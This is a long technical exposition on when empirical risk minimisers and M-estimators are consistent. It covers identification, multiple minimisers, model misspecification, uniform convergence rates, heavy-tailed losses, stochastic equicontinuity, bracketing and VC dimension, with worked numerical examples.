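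The factor of one third is arbitrary. For exact minimisers, Δ_n < γ(ε)/2 is enough, because the excess risk is then less than γ(ε). Chu (2024), in *Consistency*, allots one third of the gap to the error at θ̂_n, one third to the error at the true optimum, and one third to slack.

If R has a single minimiser θ_0, econometricians say that the risk identifies θ_0. Uniqueness is necessary for the estimator to have a single limit, but the other two assumptions are only a convenient way to get a gap, as Shi notes in *Consistency of Extremum Estimators*. For example, the risk σ² + (θ − μ)² has a gap of ε² even on the whole real line.

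The size of the gap depends on the data as well as on the loss. In an exercise from Chu's notes, Y = β_0X + e, where e has mean zero given X, and the learner picks β from [−1, 1] by least squares. An envelope is 2(Y² + X²), so the uniform law holds, and the risk is

R(β) = E e² + (β − β_0)² E X²

The gap at distance ε is therefore ε² E X². If E X² = 1, then a uniform gap below 0.005 keeps the least-squares estimate within 0.1 of β_0. If E X² = 0.01, the uniform gap has to be a hundred times smaller. If X is always zero, every β has the same risk and the data contain no information about β_0 at all. (The exercise needs E X² > 0 but does not say so.)

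For likelihoods, identification is a question about densities. The loss is −ln f_θ(x), and suppose that the data come from f_θ0. Then

R(θ_0) − R(θ) = E ln [f_θ(X) / f_θ0(X)] ≤ ln E [f_θ(X) / f_θ0(X)] ≤ ln 1 = 0

Jensen's inequality for the concave logarithm gives the first bound. The second holds because f_θ is a density, so the expected ratio is at most 1. Equality requires f_θ and f_θ0 to be the same density. So the true parameter is the only minimiser exactly when no other parameter in Θ produces the same distribution. Some common models don't satisfy this condition.

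### Several minimisers

The proof of the argmin theorem allowed Θ* to contain any number of parameters. It shows that every empirical minimiser is close to some true minimiser. Mallik (2026) calls this property outer localisation in *Orbit-Hausdorff Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimators for the Folded Normal Model*. The proof does not show that every true minimiser has an empirical minimiser nearby. If both properties hold, the two sets converge in Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point of either set to the other set. Shi therefore calls outer localisation "half-Hausdorff" consistency.

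The missing half can fail badly even when the uniform gap tends to zero. In an example from *Asymptotics of constrained M-estimation under convexity* (Brunel, 2025), Θ is the unit ball, X is a standard normal vector, and the loss is the inner product of x and θ. Every θ has risk 0, so the whole ball minimises R. The empirical risk is the inner product of the sample mean X̄ and θ, so the uniform gap is ‖X̄‖, which tends to zero. The only empirical minimiser is −X̄/‖X̄‖, which is always at distance 1 from the centre of the ball, even though the centre minimises R. In one dimension the ball is [−1, 1], and the empirical minimiser is −1 or 1, depending on the sign of X̄. That sign almost surely changes infinitely often, so the empirical minimiser does not converge.

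The empirical minimiser can also fail to converge to a single point when the risk has several isolated minimisers. Let the loss be (θ² − 1)² + xθ on [−2, 2], where X has mean zero. The risk (θ² − 1)² has minimisers at −1 and 1. The empirical risk has an extra term X̄θ, which tilts the curve slightly, so for large n its only minimiser is near −1 if X̄ is positive and near 1 if X̄ is negative.

Mallik proposes a condition, "isolated components", for convergence to every minimiser. It requires that there are finitely many true minimisers and that, for each of them and every δ > 0, the risk outside the ball of radius δ around it exceeds the minimum by a positive amount. This can hold only if the minimiser is unique, because a small enough ball around one minimiser excludes any other, where the risk is just as low. In the tilted example, a small ball around 1 excludes −1. When the minimiser is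 unique, outer localisation is already enough. Mallik's theorems still hold, because they treat all parameters related by a symmetry as a single point, and the models in question have only one such point that minimises the risk.

One of these models is the folded normal distribution, which is the distribution of Y = |X| when X is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The density of Y is the same for μ and −μ, so if the true (μ, σ) is (2, 1), the risk has minimisers at (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Two analysts with different samples might estimate μ as 1.98 and −2.03. These estimates describe nearly the same distribution of Y, but their average, −0.025, describes a very different one. Mallik measures the distance between two parameters after choosing the sign that brings them closer, so these estimates of μ are 0.05 apart.

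In this distance the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the truth in probability. The parameter set is not compact, so Mallik first shows that, with probability tending to one, all the maximisers lie in a fixed compact set, and then applies a uniform law there. The full set of estimates also approaches both (2, 1) and (−2, 1), because changing the sign of μ leaves the loss unchanged at every observation, which gives the empirical risk the same symmetry as the risk. An empirical minimiser near (2, 1) therefore has a mirror image near (−2, 1) that is also a minimiser. In the tilted example, the risk was symmetric but the individual losses were not.

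If the true mean is 0, the two minimisers merge and the risk gap becomes very small. With σ known to be 1, the risk at μ = 0.1 exceeds the minimum by about 0.000025, compared with 0.005 for an ordinary normal mean. The estimate is still consistent, but Mallik shows that its error shrinks like n^(−1/4) rather than the usual n^(−1/2).

Mixtures have a larger symmetry, because relabelling the components does not change the density. A mixture of k normal distributions has k weights, k means and k standard deviations. With three different components, six parameter vectors give the same density, and with ten, 3,628,800 do. Mallik keeps the weights away from zero and restricts the means and log standard deviations to a bounded interval. Without bounds on the variances, the likelihood would be unbounded. The restricted parameter set is compact, a multiple of 1 + x² is an envelope, and the estimates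 converge almost surely up to relabelling. This assumes that the true parameter lies in the restricted set and that its components are all different.

A mixture model with too many components is not identifiable even up to relabelling. Suppose the data are standard normal, and the model is a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. Setting both means to 0 gives the true density, whatever the weights. So does giving all the weight to a component with mean 0, whatever the other mean. The minimisers therefore form line segments. On a compact Θ, the fitted density still approaches the true one, by outer localisation and continuity, but the fitted parameters may not converge. *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions* (Redner, 1981) extended Wald's consistency results to such models, including clustering with an unknown number of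 clusters.

Sometimes the goal is to estimate the whole set Θ*. For example, if a survey records incomes only in brackets, any mean income between the average lower end and the average upper end is compatible with the data. The learner can then keep every parameter whose empirical risk is within τ_n of the lowest. A true minimiser has empirical risk at most R* + Δ_n, and the lowest empirical risk is at least R* − Δ_n. So if τ_n ≥ 2Δ_n, the learner keeps all of Θ*, and if τ_n tends to zero, everything else it keeps is close to Θ* by the argmin theorem. In Brunel's example, ‖X̄‖ is of order 1/√n, so setting τ_n = (ln n)/√n recovers the whole ball with probability tending to one.

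Shi takes this repair from *Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models* (Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer, 2007). A theorem in *Variational Analysis of Constrained M-Estimators* (2017) covers the case where the learner chooses a function instead of a vector. Shi objects that, in practice, two analysts with the same data could report sets that differ tenfold in size, because the theory restricts only the rate at which τ_n shrinks.

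### When the best parameter is a poor one

Consistency compares the learner with the best parameter in Θ, which may itself be bad. Write R_B for the lowest risk that any prediction function can achieve, inside or outside Θ. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf split the total shortfall into two parts:

R(θ̂_n) − R_B = [R(θ̂_n) − R*] + [R* − R_B]

The uniform law controls the excess risk R(θ̂_n) − R*, also called the estimation error. The approximation error, R* − R_B, does not depend on the sample, so more data cannot reduce it.

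Suppose that X is uniform on [−1, 1], that Y = X², and that the learner predicts Y by θX with θ in [−1, 1]. Under squared loss the risk is 1/5 + θ²/3, so ERM converges to θ = 0, which always predicts zero and has risk 0.2. The function x² has risk 0, so the approximation error is 0.2. If the learner can add a constant, the best predictor is 1/3 for every x, with risk about 0.089. Adding a quadratic term removes the approximation error. Enlarging Θ never increases the approximation error, but the uniform gap of the larger class is at least as large. The lookup tables in the first section were an extreme case, with no approximation error and an estimation error of 1/2.

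Likelihoods have an analogous problem when the model is wrong. If the data have density g and no f_θ equals g, then

R(θ) = −E ln g(X) + E ln [g(X) / f_θ(X)]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between g and f_θ, which is zero if the densities agree and positive otherwise. Only this term depends on θ, so under the conditions of the argmin theorem, maximum likelihood converges to the parameter with the smallest divergence, if that parameter is unique. Shalizi, reviewing Halbert White's monograph on misspecified models, describes this as redefining consistency to mean convergence to the best approximation instead of the truth.

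The best approximation within a model can still be poor. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) uses the exponential density λe^(−λx) as an example. The loss is λx − ln λ, and the estimate is 1/X̄ whatever the true distribution. If the data are uniform on [0, 2], the estimate converges to 1. The fitted distribution then has the right mean, but it gives a probability of 13.5% to values above 2, which never occur. The exponential model also overstates the standard error of the estimate, giving about 1/√n. The "sandwich" formula in the same notes, which does not assume that the model is correct, gives about 0.58/√n.

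Consistency also concerns one distribution at a time. Let X equal one million with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, so that its mean is 1, and estimate the mean by least squares on [−1, 1]. A sample of 1,000 is all zeros with probability 99.9%, in which case the estimate is 0 and the excess risk is 1. ERM is consistent here because X has a finite second moment, but we can make the required sample arbitrarily large by making the large value larger and rarer.

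No other method avoids this. Areces and Duchi (2025), in *Distribution free M-estimation*, ask when some method can make the excess risk tend to zero uniformly over all distributions. For convex losses on a compact convex set Θ, apart from some trivial cases, they find that the answer depends almost entirely on the slopes of the losses. On every compact subset of the interior of Θ, one constant must bound these slopes for all observations. The slope of squared loss grows with |x|, so no such constant exists when the data are unbounded.

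The guarantees for ERM also assume that the learner finds a parameter with nearly the lowest empirical risk in Θ. If the optimiser stops at a poor local minimum, η_n may stay large however much data there is, and a small Δ_n then doesn't guarantee that the chosen parameter's risk is close to the lowest in Θ.

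## How much data does uniform convergence take?

The bound 2Δ_n + η_n on the excess risk is useful at a given sample size only if one knows how small Δ_n is at that size. The theorem for compact sets and continuous losses guarantees that Δ_n converges to zero but gives no rate, and the convergence can be very slow, for two reasons.

One is the tails of the loss. Even at a single fixed θ, a finite expectation does not determine how fast R_n(θ) approaches R(θ). Let Y = l(θ, X) − R(θ), and let U(x) be the part of E|Y| that comes from values of |Y| of at least x. Ruf and Waudby-Smith (2025), in *Concentration inequalities for strong laws and laws of the iterated logarithm*, prove that for 0 < ε ≤ 1 and any λ between 0 and 1/2,

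P(|R_k(θ) − R(θ)| ≥ ε for some k ≥ n) ≤ (262/ε²) [n^(2λ − 1) + U(n^λ)]

If E|Y| is finite, U(n^λ) tends to zero, but it can do so as slowly as one likes.

The other reason is how much the loss varies with θ. The sinusoid sin(2πwx) never exceeds 1, yet no single sample size keeps the gap small on every frequency interval [1, W], because the gap on the whole half-line is at least 1 for every n. Getting a rate requires limiting both the tails and the variation.

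### A net and Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose that the loss lies in [0, 1], that Θ is a ball of radius B in d dimensions, and that for every x

|l(θ, x) − l(θ', x)| ≤ L‖θ − θ'‖

A loss with this property is L-Lipschitz in θ. The proof has the same outline as before, but now the same radius works at every θ, so we can count the balls.

Step 1: the net. Let r = ε/(4L). Pick points of Θ one after another, each more than r away from all earlier ones, until no further point fits. Every parameter is then within r of some chosen point. The balls of radius r/2 around the N chosen points do not overlap, and they all lie in a ball of radius B + r/2. Comparing volumes gives N(r/2)^d ≤ (B + r/2)^d, and so

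N ≤ (1 + 2B/r)^d = (1 + 8LB/ε)^d

Duchi and Larsen (2019) give this argument in *Stats 300b*, along with a lower bound of (B/r)^d on the number of balls of radius r needed to cover Θ.

Step 2: one point of the net. Let U_1, ..., U_n be independent variables in [0, 1]. Hoeffding's inequality, as stated in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), is then

E exp(t Σ (U_i − E U_i)) ≤ exp(nt²/8) for every t > 0

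By Markov's inequality, the average of the U_i exceeds its expectation by more than s with probability at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). The best choice is t = 4s, which gives exp(−2ns²). The same bound holds for deviations below the expectation, so at a fixed θ

P(|R_n(θ) − R(θ)| > s) ≤ 2 exp(−2ns²)

Step 3 extends the bound to all N points of the net. With s = ε/2, the probability that any of them has a discrepancy above ε/2 is at most 2N exp(−nε²/2).

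Step 4: all of Θ. Moving from θ to the nearest point of the net changes the risk and the empirical risk by at most Lr = ε/4 each. If every point of the net has a discrepancy of at most ε/2, every θ therefore has one of at most ε/4 + ε/2 + ε/4 = ε. Hence

P(Δ_n > ε) ≤ 2(1 + 8LB/ε)^d exp(−nε²/2)

This is at most δ as soon as

n ≥ (2/ε²) [d ln(1 + 8LB/ε) + ln(2/δ)]

With L = B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 9,500 observations are enough for d = 10, and about 880,000 for d = 1,000. For a single parameter value fixed in advance, 185 are enough.

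Each extra parameter requires about 880 more observations here. Reducing the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds only about 920. Halving ε to 0.05 adds much more, raising the requirement for d = 10 from 9,500 to about 43,600. A learner who wants an excess risk of at most 0.1 needs this smaller ε, because the excess risk can be twice the gap.

The net for d = 10 may have as many as 10^19 points, but the sample size depends on that number only through its logarithm. For the same reason, the sinusoid needs less data than it seemed to. After rescaling the loss to [0, 1], the formula gives about 5,400 observations for a gap of at most 0.2 over all frequencies from 1 to 10^8, with probability 95%.

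### Sufficient is not necessary

These sample sizes are sufficient, and they can be far larger than necessary. In Brunel's example on the unit ball, suppose that ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and rescale the loss to (1 + ⟨θ, x⟩)/2, where ⟨θ, x⟩ is the inner product. The uniform gap is then

Δ_n = ‖X̄ − μ‖/2

The expected square of this gap is at most 1/(4n) in any dimension, so by Markov's inequality 500 observations keep the gap below 0.1 with probability at least 95%. With L = 1/2 and d = 1,000, the net bound requires about 743,000 observations. It allows for a separate deviation at each point of the net, although here a single vector, X̄ − μ, determines all the discrepancies.

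For other Lipschitz losses, the amount of data needed can grow with d. By the lower bound on covers, the unit ball contains at least 2^d points that are more than 1/2 apart. Let the loss be 1/2 everywhere except on a cone of height 1/4 and slope 1 around each of these points. Each observation is a fresh set of independent fair coin tosses, one per point, which decide whether each cone points up or down. The loss is 1-Lipschitz and lies in [0, 1], and the risk is 1/2 everywhere. If n ≤ d, there is at least an 86% chance that all n tosses agree for at least one of the points, and then Δ_n = 1/4. So an argument that uses only L, B and the range of the loss cannot remove the dependence on d.

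Even a sharp bound on Δ_n may overstate the learner's error. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* gives the order of the supremum as n^(−1/2) for a class that is not too large. Bounds restricted to parameters near the minimiser can be tighter if the variance of the difference in loss shrinks along with the excess risk, as in the earlier example of estimating a mean. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) uses the same idea for logistic risk. A bound over the whole ball would be too loose, but the early-stopped parameter's small excess risk confines it to a thin shell around the minimiser, so a bound over the shell is enough.

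### When the dimension grows with the sample

Analysts with more data often fit larger models, so d may grow with n. The learning problem then changes with n, so the theorem for a fixed Θ does not apply, but the net bound does. If L and B are fixed and d/n tends to zero, the right-hand side of the bound tends to zero for every ε, fast enough for the Borel–Cantelli lemma to give almost sure convergence. Uniform convergence therefore holds when d = √n, but it can fail when d is a fixed fraction of n. In the example with the cones, d = n/10 leaves a gap that stays above 0.09 however large n becomes.

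The relevant quantity in the inner product example was the spread of the data, and something similar is true of logistic regression, where the label y is 1 or −1 and the loss is ln(1 + exp(−y⟨x, θ⟩)). Let Σ = E XXᵀ be the matrix of second moments of the inputs. Its trace tr Σ is the total second moment, and its norm ‖Σ‖ is the largest second moment in any one direction. The ratio tr Σ/‖Σ‖ is called the effective rank. For 3,000 uncorrelated inputs with mean zero, the effective rank is 3,000 if the variances are equal and about 8.6 if they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/3000.

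Nakakita (2024), in *Dimension-free uniform concentration bound for logistic regression*, proves that on a ball of parameters, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ_n ≤ c [√((tr Σ + (1 + ‖Σ‖)(1 + ln(1/δ)))/n) + ‖Σ‖ √(1 + ln(1/δ))/n]

The constant c depends on the radius of the ball and on how concentrated the inputs are, but not on d. The labels need not follow the logistic model, but every Lipschitz function of the inputs, after standardisation, must have tails as light as those of a normal variable.

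An older argument also gives a bound that does not depend on d, but this bound multiplies the effective rank by ln(1/δ). An almost sure law requires failure probabilities with a finite sum, such as δ = 1/n², for which ln(1/δ) = 2 ln n. The older bound therefore needs (effective rank) × (ln n)/n to tend to zero. Nakakita's bound adds ln(1/δ) to the effective rank instead, so it needs only (effective rank)/n to tend to zero.

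Nakakita also ran 100 simulations with d = 3,000 and n = 1,000. With the decaying variances, the fitted classifier was right on 74.7% of the training data and 71.3% of the test data. With equal variances, it was right on all of the training data and 64.5% of the test data. Both cases had three times as many parameters as observations, but training accuracy was far above test accuracy only with equal variances.

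The theorem is still a long way from explaining the first result numerically. With its explicit constants and 95% confidence, it bounds the gap for the decaying variances by more than 10, when simply choosing θ = 0 has a risk of ln 2, about 0.69. Nakakita (2025), in *Improved generalization bounds for binary linear classification via isoperimetry*, sharpened the bound considerably by splitting the gap into its expectation and its fluctuation. For a loss with slope at most L in ⟨x, θ⟩, and without an intercept, the expected value of the largest R(θ) − R_n(θ) is at most

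2LB √(tr Σ/n)

For normal inputs with mean zero and logistic labels, the gap exceeds its expectation by more than LB√(2‖Σ‖ ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. In the simulated setting the first term is 0.19 and the second is 0.09 (allowing for both signs of the discrepancy), so the bound drops from over 10 to about 0.27. The result also covers the hinge loss of support vector machines. The constants get worse if the true model has a large intercept, but this may be an artefact of the proof. In simulations with d = n = 500, the variance of the largest gap found stayed about the same as the intercept went from 0 to 15.

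The split is also useful when d grows in proportion to n. Nakakita considers normal inputs with covariance I/d and a ball whose radius grows like √d. The fluctuation still vanishes, so the gap gets close to its expectation as n grows, but that expectation need not go to zero.

### Losses without a bound

Logistic loss and squared loss are unbounded if the inputs are. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses the expectation of an exponential of the loss, which is infinite for heavy tails. A single observation can then change the average substantially. Suppose that a loss exceeds s with probability s^(−3/2) for every s ≥ 1. Among 10,000 observations, there is a 1% chance that at least one loss exceeds 10,000 and so adds more than 1 to the average. With a million observations, the chance that a single loss adds more than 1 to the average is still 0.1%.

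This is particularly bad for a net. Suppose we know only that the loss has variance at most 1/4 at each θ, and use Chebyshev's inequality in place of Hoeffding's. Each point of the net then fails with probability at most 1/(nε²), so the union bound requires n to grow in proportion to the number of points rather than with its logarithm. In the example with d = 10, the requirement rises from 9,500 observations to about 2 × 10^22.

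If the tails are light, clipping the loss solves the problem with a modest increase in sample size. Suppose the envelope F exceeds s with probability at most e^(−s), and we clip all losses at 2 ln n. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, clipping changes no loss in the sample, and the expected loss above the clipping level is tiny. The net argument then applies to the clipped loss, whose range grows only like ln n, so the required sample size grows by a factor of order (ln n)². *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves uniform convergence by clipping first and then using a net.

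With heavier tails, the rate depends on which moments are finite. If the loss at a fixed θ has a finite moment of order q, with 1 ≤ q < 2, its average converges faster than n^(−(1 − 1/q)) almost surely, a classical result that Ruf and Waudby-Smith recover from their inequalities. In *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, Aminian (2026) derives uniform bounds from a bounded moment of order q between 1 and 2 and reports the same exponent for the rate. At this rate, halving the error takes 4 times as much data for q = 2, 8 times for q = 1.5, and 2,048 times for q = 1.1. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (2026) obtains the same rate for the learner's expected gap, multiplied by a measure of how strongly the chosen parameter depends on the sample. If only the first moment is finite, no power of n gives a rate that holds for all distributions.

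Most losses in practice are non-negative, however, and this helps a good deal. A huge loss can pull the average up, but nothing can pull it far down. In terms of exponentials, for u ≥ 0 and 1 < p ≤ 2,

e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p

so the expectation of exp(−t × loss) is under control as soon as the p-th moment is finite. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, turn this into a uniform bound for infinite families, where Aminian's one-sided bound covered finite ones. Let M be the largest p-th moment of the loss over Θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every θ satisfies

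R(θ) ≤ R_n(θ) + 2C_n + M^(1/p) [p ln(1/δ)/((p − 1)n)]^((p − 1)/p)

Here C_n is the Rademacher complexity, the expected supremum over θ of the average of the n losses after each is multiplied by an independent random sign. It measures how well the losses can match random noise. For M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.024 if p = 2 and 0.097 if p = 1.5, where the variance may be infinite. As Eshima and colleagues note, a finite M does not by itself make C_n small, so C_n still needs a separate bound.

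The three-part split of the excess risk shows that ERM needs this direction. The other direction matters only at the fixed minimiser θ*. Heavy tails can still make the term at θ* large, and the probability of this falls only polynomially in n.

To control both directions with high confidence, the learner can replace the average with a more robust estimate of the risk and minimise that. *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* (2014) did this because averages perform poorly under heavy tails. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) had instead kept the average and measured deviations relative to the size of the loss, with new proofs for results of Vapnik's whose published proofs seemed incorrect or incomplete. A simple robust estimate is the median of means, which splits the sample into blocks, averages the loss in each, and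 takes the median of the averages. One enormous observation distorts only one block's average and leaves the median almost unchanged. The median is wrong only if about half of the block averages are wrong, and the probability of this falls exponentially in the number of blocks, as an argument using a net requires.

Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, show that the number of observations needed for a uniform error of ε is of order

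(v/ε^p)^(1/(p − 1)) × [ln N + ln(1/δ)]

where v bounds the p-th central moments, 1 < p ≤ 2, and N is the size of a suitable net. For p = 2 this has the same form as the bound for losses in [0, 1]. The net only has to approximate the averages in most blocks, so the result also covers linear regression with any continuous loss, provided the weights are bounded. The constants are not meant for planning a study. With p = 2, v = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem asks for at least 7,002 blocks of 10.24 million observations each, about 72 billion in all.

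## Can continuity, compactness or independence be relaxed?

A threshold classifier labels a number x as +1 if x is greater than θ and as −1 otherwise. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, it jumps at θ = x for every observation, so the basic theorem, which assumes a continuous loss, does not apply. The uniform law still holds, for any distribution of the data and even if θ ranges over the whole real line. Several weaker conditions cover cases like this, and some also allow dependent data.

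### Jumps and missing endpoints

Tauchen's version of the theorem assumes only that the loss is continuous at each fixed θ with probability one. Suppose X is uniform on [0, 1] and Θ = [0, 1]. Every observation causes a jump somewhere, but the loss is discontinuous at a given θ only if X = θ, which has probability zero. The oscillation on a ball of radius r around θ is 1 if x is within r of θ and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is at most 2r. Step 1 of the basic proof therefore still works, and so do the later steps.

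Shi applies this version to Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from the sign of the inner product of x and θ and picks the θ with the fewest wrong predictions. The condition holds if that inner product has a continuous distribution for every θ in Θ, so Θ cannot contain 0, where the product is always zero and a tiny change in θ can flip the prediction. Tauchen's condition also fails for the threshold classifier if X takes only the values 0 and 1, because the loss then jumps at θ = 1 whenever X = 1.

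Andrews (1992) showed in *Generic Uniform Convergence* that total boundedness can replace compactness. A set is totally bounded if, for every radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover it. In Euclidean space this means that the set is bounded. But boundedness was not enough for x/θ on (0, 1], because that function gets steeper without limit as θ approaches 0, so one must also assume that a single radius keeps the oscillation small at every θ.

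Pötscher and Prucha (1994), in *Generic uniform convergence and equicontinuity concepts for random functions*, showed that relaxing compactness in this way is only a convenience, because under that assumption the functions extend to the missing boundary points and the enlarged set is compact. For example, the function xθ on (0, 1] extends to θ = 0, but x/θ does not.

### Stochastic equicontinuity

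A sequence of functions is equicontinuous if, for every ε, one δ limits the change over distances below δ to at most ε for all the functions at once. The moving spike is not equicontinuous, because its sides have slope 2n. For random functions, a small probability of failure is acceptable. Write G_n = R_n − R. The sequence G_n is stochastically equicontinuous if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

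lim sup over n of P(sup over ‖θ − θ'‖ < δ of |G_n(θ) − G_n(θ')| > ε) < ε

The inner supremum runs over all pairs of nearby parameters, so the same sample has to be good for all of them.

Newey (1991), in *Uniform Convergence in Probability and Stochastic Equicontinuity*, proved that this is exactly what pointwise convergence lacks. Let Θ be compact and R continuous. Then Δ_n tends to zero in probability if and only if

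- R_n(θ) tends to R(θ) in probability at each θ, and
- G_n is stochastically equicontinuous.

Newey also lets R change with n, as long as the sequence of limits is equicontinuous.

The proof is short. Given ε, take the δ from the definition and cover Θ with finitely many balls of radius δ, centred at θ_1, ..., θ_K. Every θ is within δ of some centre, so

Δ_n ≤ max over k of |G_n(θ_k)| + sup over ‖θ − θ'‖ < δ of |G_n(θ) − G_n(θ')|

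The maximum tends to zero by pointwise convergence, and the supremum exceeds ε with probability below ε for large n. Conversely, |G_n(θ) − G_n(θ')| is at most 2Δ_n, so uniform convergence implies both conditions.

Nothing here requires independent observations, or even that R_n is an average of losses. This was Newey's aim, since many econometric criteria are more complicated than averages. One example is an average over all pairs of observations:

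R_n(θ) = [2/(n(n − 1))] Σ over i < j of m(X_i, X_j, θ)

Suppose the criterion is the average of m(x, x', θ) = (|x − x'| − θ)² over all pairs of n observations. Its minimiser over the real line is the average distance between two observations. Each observation appears in n − 1 terms, so the terms are dependent even if the observations are independent.

To verify stochastic equicontinuity, Newey uses a Lipschitz condition:

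|R_n(θ) − R_n(θ')| ≤ B_n h(‖θ − θ'‖)

where h(t) tends to zero with t, and the random variables B_n are bounded in probability (for every η > 0, some constant M satisfies P(B_n > M) < η for all n). For an average of losses, it is enough that

|l(θ, x) − l(θ', x)| ≤ b(x) h(‖θ − θ'‖) with E b(X) < ∞

B_n is then the average of the b(X_i), and Markov's inequality bounds P(B_n > M) by E b(X)/M. For squared loss on [−B, B], we can take b(x) = 2|x| + 2B and h(t) = t. A similar bound works for the pairs example, so the criterion converges uniformly if θ lies in a closed bounded interval and X has a finite variance.

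The threshold classifier's individual losses have jumps, so they fail the Lipschitz condition. Its empirical risk is still stochastically equicontinuous, because the uniform law holds and Newey's theorem shows that this implies stochastic equicontinuity.

### Two routes to the same theorem

The basic proof instead used small expected oscillations and a law of large numbers for those oscillations. Pötscher and Prucha call a law for the suprema and infima of the loss over small balls a local law. For independent observations from one distribution, local laws require no extra assumption, because the supremum over a ball is also a function of a single observation. For dependent data, they can fail even when the ordinary law holds at every θ.

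An example from Pötscher and Prucha shows this with perfectly dependent observations. Let X_1 be uniform on [0, 1], and let every later observation equal X_1. The loss is 1 if x = θ and 0 otherwise. At each fixed θ, the true risk is 0 and the empirical risk is almost surely 0 for all n. The expected oscillation on a ball of radius r is at most 2r. But at θ = X_1 the empirical risk is 1 for every n, so the uniform gap stays at 1. With independent observations, the gap would be 1/n.

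The local law fails here. For every n, the average oscillation on a given ball is 1 if X_1 falls in the ball and 0 if it doesn't, so it does not approach its expectation. Stochastic equicontinuity necessarily fails too. Small expected oscillation is therefore a weaker condition than stochastic equicontinuity, and using it instead requires assuming the stronger local laws.

Pötscher and Prucha prove that the two routes cover the same problems under a suitable form of domination. They consider the local route more flexible for almost sure convergence. For that kind of convergence, the other route needs an almost sure version of stochastic equicontinuity, and there are few simple ways to check this apart from Lipschitz conditions.

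### Brackets

Another approach drops the topology of Θ altogether and looks only at the losses as functions of x. A bracket is a pair of functions, lower(x) ≤ upper(x), both with finite expectation. It contains a parameter θ if

lower(x) ≤ l(θ, x) ≤ upper(x) for every x

A bracket is an ε-bracket if E[upper(X) − lower(X)] ≤ ε. The bracketing number at ε is the smallest number of ε-brackets that together contain every θ in Θ. Banerjee (2010) gives the main theorem in *Empirical Processes*: if the bracketing number is finite for every ε > 0, then Δ_n tends to zero almost surely.

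To prove it, fix ε and take finitely many ε-brackets that contain all of Θ. Suppose θ is in bracket k. Its empirical risk is at most the sample average of upper_k, and its risk is at least E lower_k(X), which is at least E upper_k(X) − ε. Hence

R_n(θ) − R(θ) ≤ [average of upper_k(X_i) − E upper_k(X)] + ε

In the same way,

R_n(θ) − R(θ) ≥ [average of lower_k(X_i) − E lower_k(X)] − ε

There are only finitely many terms in square brackets, and each tends to zero by the strong law. So the limit superior of Δ_n is at most ε, and ε was arbitrary.

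The basic theorem is a special case. Take the finitely many balls from its proof and let upper_k(x) and lower_k(x) be the supremum and infimum of the loss over ball k. They differ by at most twice the oscillation, whose expectation is below ε, so these are 2ε-brackets. Domination makes their expectations finite, continuity makes them narrow, and compactness makes them finite in number. (The local suprema in Wellner's proof are upper brackets too.)

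Brackets also work for the threshold classifier. If X has a continuous distribution, its deciles divide the real line into ten intervals. All thresholds in the same interval give the same loss at each x outside it. The bracket for that interval uses this common loss outside the interval, and inside it the lower function is 0 and the upper function is 1. The two functions differ with probability 0.1, so ten 0.1-brackets cover every threshold, whatever the continuous distribution. If some values of X have positive probability, one can make such values cut points and treat them separately, so that no interval contains one in its interior. The two-valued X that violated Tauchen's condition then causes no difficulty.

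One of Banerjee's examples shows how to save a uniform law when the loss has an infinite expectation. The absolute loss |x − θ|, whose empirical minimiser is the sample median, has an infinite expectation under the Cauchy distribution. But subtracting the loss at a fixed parameter a gives

|x − θ| − |x − a|

which is never larger than |θ − a| in absolute value. On a bounded interval of θ, finitely many brackets suffice for every ε, with no moment condition on X. The subtraction changes all parameters' empirical risks by the same amount, so the minimiser stays where it was.

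### Glivenko–Cantelli classes and the VC dimension

A family of functions whose sample averages converge uniformly to their expectations, almost surely under P, is called a Glivenko–Cantelli class for P. Finite bracketing numbers are sufficient for this but not necessary. For a bounded loss, and apart from measurability, Banerjee gives a condition that is both. Let N_n(ε) be the smallest number of functions such that every loss in the family is within ε of one of them on the sample, in root-mean-square distance. The family is Glivenko–Cantelli for P if and only if, for every ε > 0,

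E[ln N_n(ε)]/n → 0

The lookup tables fail this test because they can produce all 2^n patterns of right and wrong labels on n distinct points, so for small ε the logarithm grows in proportion to n. Thresholds pass it because they produce at most n + 1 patterns, and ln(n + 1)/n tends to zero.

The count for thresholds doesn't depend on P, so a condition on the family alone may be enough. A family of events shatters a set of k points if, for each of the 2^k subsets, some event contains that subset and none of the other points. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. Half-lines of the form x ≤ t have VC dimension 1, because no such half-line contains the larger of two points without the smaller. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because an interval that contains the outer two of three points must also contain the middle one.

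If the VC dimension v is finite, the events pick out at most (n + 1)^v subsets of n points. The logarithm of this number is at most v ln(n + 1), which is small compared with n for large n. If the dimension is infinite, then for every n the family shatters some set of 10n points. Let X be uniform on those points. After n observations, some event contains all the observed points and no others, so its observed frequency is 1 but its probability is at most 0.1. Therefore no sample size is large enough for all distributions.

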